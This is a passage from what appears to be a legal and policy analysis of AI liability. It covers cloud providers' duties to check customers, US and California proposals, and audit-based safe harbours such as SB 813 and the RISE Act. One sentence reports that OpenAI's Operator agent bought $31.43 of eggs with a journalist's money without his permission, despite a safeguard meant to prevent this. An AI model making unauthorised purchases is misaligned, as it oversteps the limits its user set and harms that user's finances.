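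Providers can also perform their security role only in part. Heim and colleagues think that normal precautions by providers and their customers protect AI models against most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against hackers backed by a government. Enforcement is easier because a provider can close an account at any time, but it can't pick out one dangerous model among everything the customer is running unless it looks at the customer's code.

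These duties would cover few of the accidents likely to come before a court in liability cases. Heim and colleagues limit them to customers with enough computing power to build or deploy frontier AI, to spare everyone else. A travel agency running one agent on a few rented chips would fall outside the scheme, and so might a thief running a stolen model. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to require basic records on much smaller customers, which would increase costs and reduce privacy.

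Providers that resell models can see the content of customers' requests, so they could do more. Javadi and colleagues note that Microsoft capped how fast customers could send requests to its face analysis service, and that Amazon's service detected no more than 100 faces in an image. Providers could also vet what a customer intends to build before granting access, as a few already did for some services.

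### Customer checks in American law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked a year later. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they could have survived the revocation, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

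That proposal would not have required checks on American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers that used enough computing power for frontier AI. California's SB 1047 would have partly done this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that could train the most powerful models and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' models. SB 53 contains no such duty.

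A federal rule on chips now indirectly puts some pressure on providers to check their customers. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A provider can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they use. Because the rule is about export control, a provider could comply without asking whether an American customer had tested its agent or had received complaints about break-ins. The provider's records might still help a victim trace the agent's operator.

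A general duty to check customers would also change a provider's position in court. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, providers have reason to ask customers few questions. If the law required every provider to make the same checks, none could gain by remaining ignorant, and a customer that failed them couldn't switch to another American provider. It could still switch to a foreign one, which is why Heim and colleagues want other countries to adopt similar rules.

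The hotel has no basis in a negligence case for saying that the provider owed it a duty of care, but a statutory duty might supply one. That would depend on whether legislators meant the statutory duty to protect people like the hotel's owners or only to inform the government.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Some reformers would reward developers for submitting to checks instead of fining those that don't. The fullest version is California's SB 813, a 2025 bill under which the attorney general would license private bodies to certify developers. A developer that passed an outside audit of how it handled major risks, such as cyberattacks, could use its certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The certifiers would publish yearly reports on the remaining risks and could withdraw a certificate. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would offer similar protection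 in return for public disclosure instead of an audit.

Haykel thinks this could increase openness, because a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits has less reason to hide what it knows, but worries that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. The four-option example shows how strong that temptation could be. Under strict liability, the developer chooses plan C and expects to pay a total of $2.5 million. A certificate that requires plan C saves the developer $500,000 in expected damages, so the certifier can charge up to that much. A certifier that accepts plan B can charge up to $1.5 million, because the developer also saves $1 million on safety. Harm is four times as likely under plan B as under plan C, and the victims would probably not be compensated.

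The attorney general could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but Haykel doubts that the office would know enough to recognise one. According to Hirst and Hossain, the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which may help a little. An audit can also go out of date within months as models improve. Passing a developer's own checks does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI cleared Operator, an early agent, for limited release with a safeguard meant to prevent unauthorised purchases, but it spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission.

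Whether a developer would join a voluntary safe harbour depends on how much it expects to pay in court otherwise. In the earlier example of a $100,000 test for a hidden flaw, a developer that skipped the test expected to pay victims $300,000 on average. Suppose a certificate requires the developer to run the test and repair any flaw, at an average cost of $500,000. The developer would apply only if victims of untested models won more than half of their cases. Voluntary safe harbours therefore need strong liability for developers outside them, and would attract few developers where lawsuits usually fail.

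A certificate that required only testing and disclosure would cost $100,000, and the developer would choose to get it. It could then publish the flaw without repairing it. Deployers would have a useful warning, but victims would lose the $300,000 they could otherwise expect, and the average harm would still be $1 million. An exception for recklessness, like the one in the RISE Act, might stop a developer from ignoring a flaw it had found. The hospitals that Miller and Tucker studied also adopted encryption, the one precaution that the law rewarded, but did not have fewer publicised breaches.

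Legislators could offer less than full immunity. An audit might protect a developer only from punitive damages, or create a presumption that the developer took care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A certified developer could pay into such a fund in return for its immunity. The hotel would get some of its money back. If developers with worse accident records had to contribute more, they would still have a financial reason to prevent accidents.

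SB 813 and the RISE Act are written for developers, but a safe harbour might work better for cloud providers that only rent out chips. An auditor can easily confirm that such a provider identified its customers, kept its logs and acted on complaints, which is most of what it can do. Methods for testing AI agents are much less settled, so a developer's certificate covers a smaller share of the risk. But a provider that is unlikely to lose a lawsuit has little use for immunity, so a direct duty to take those steps would probably achieve more.
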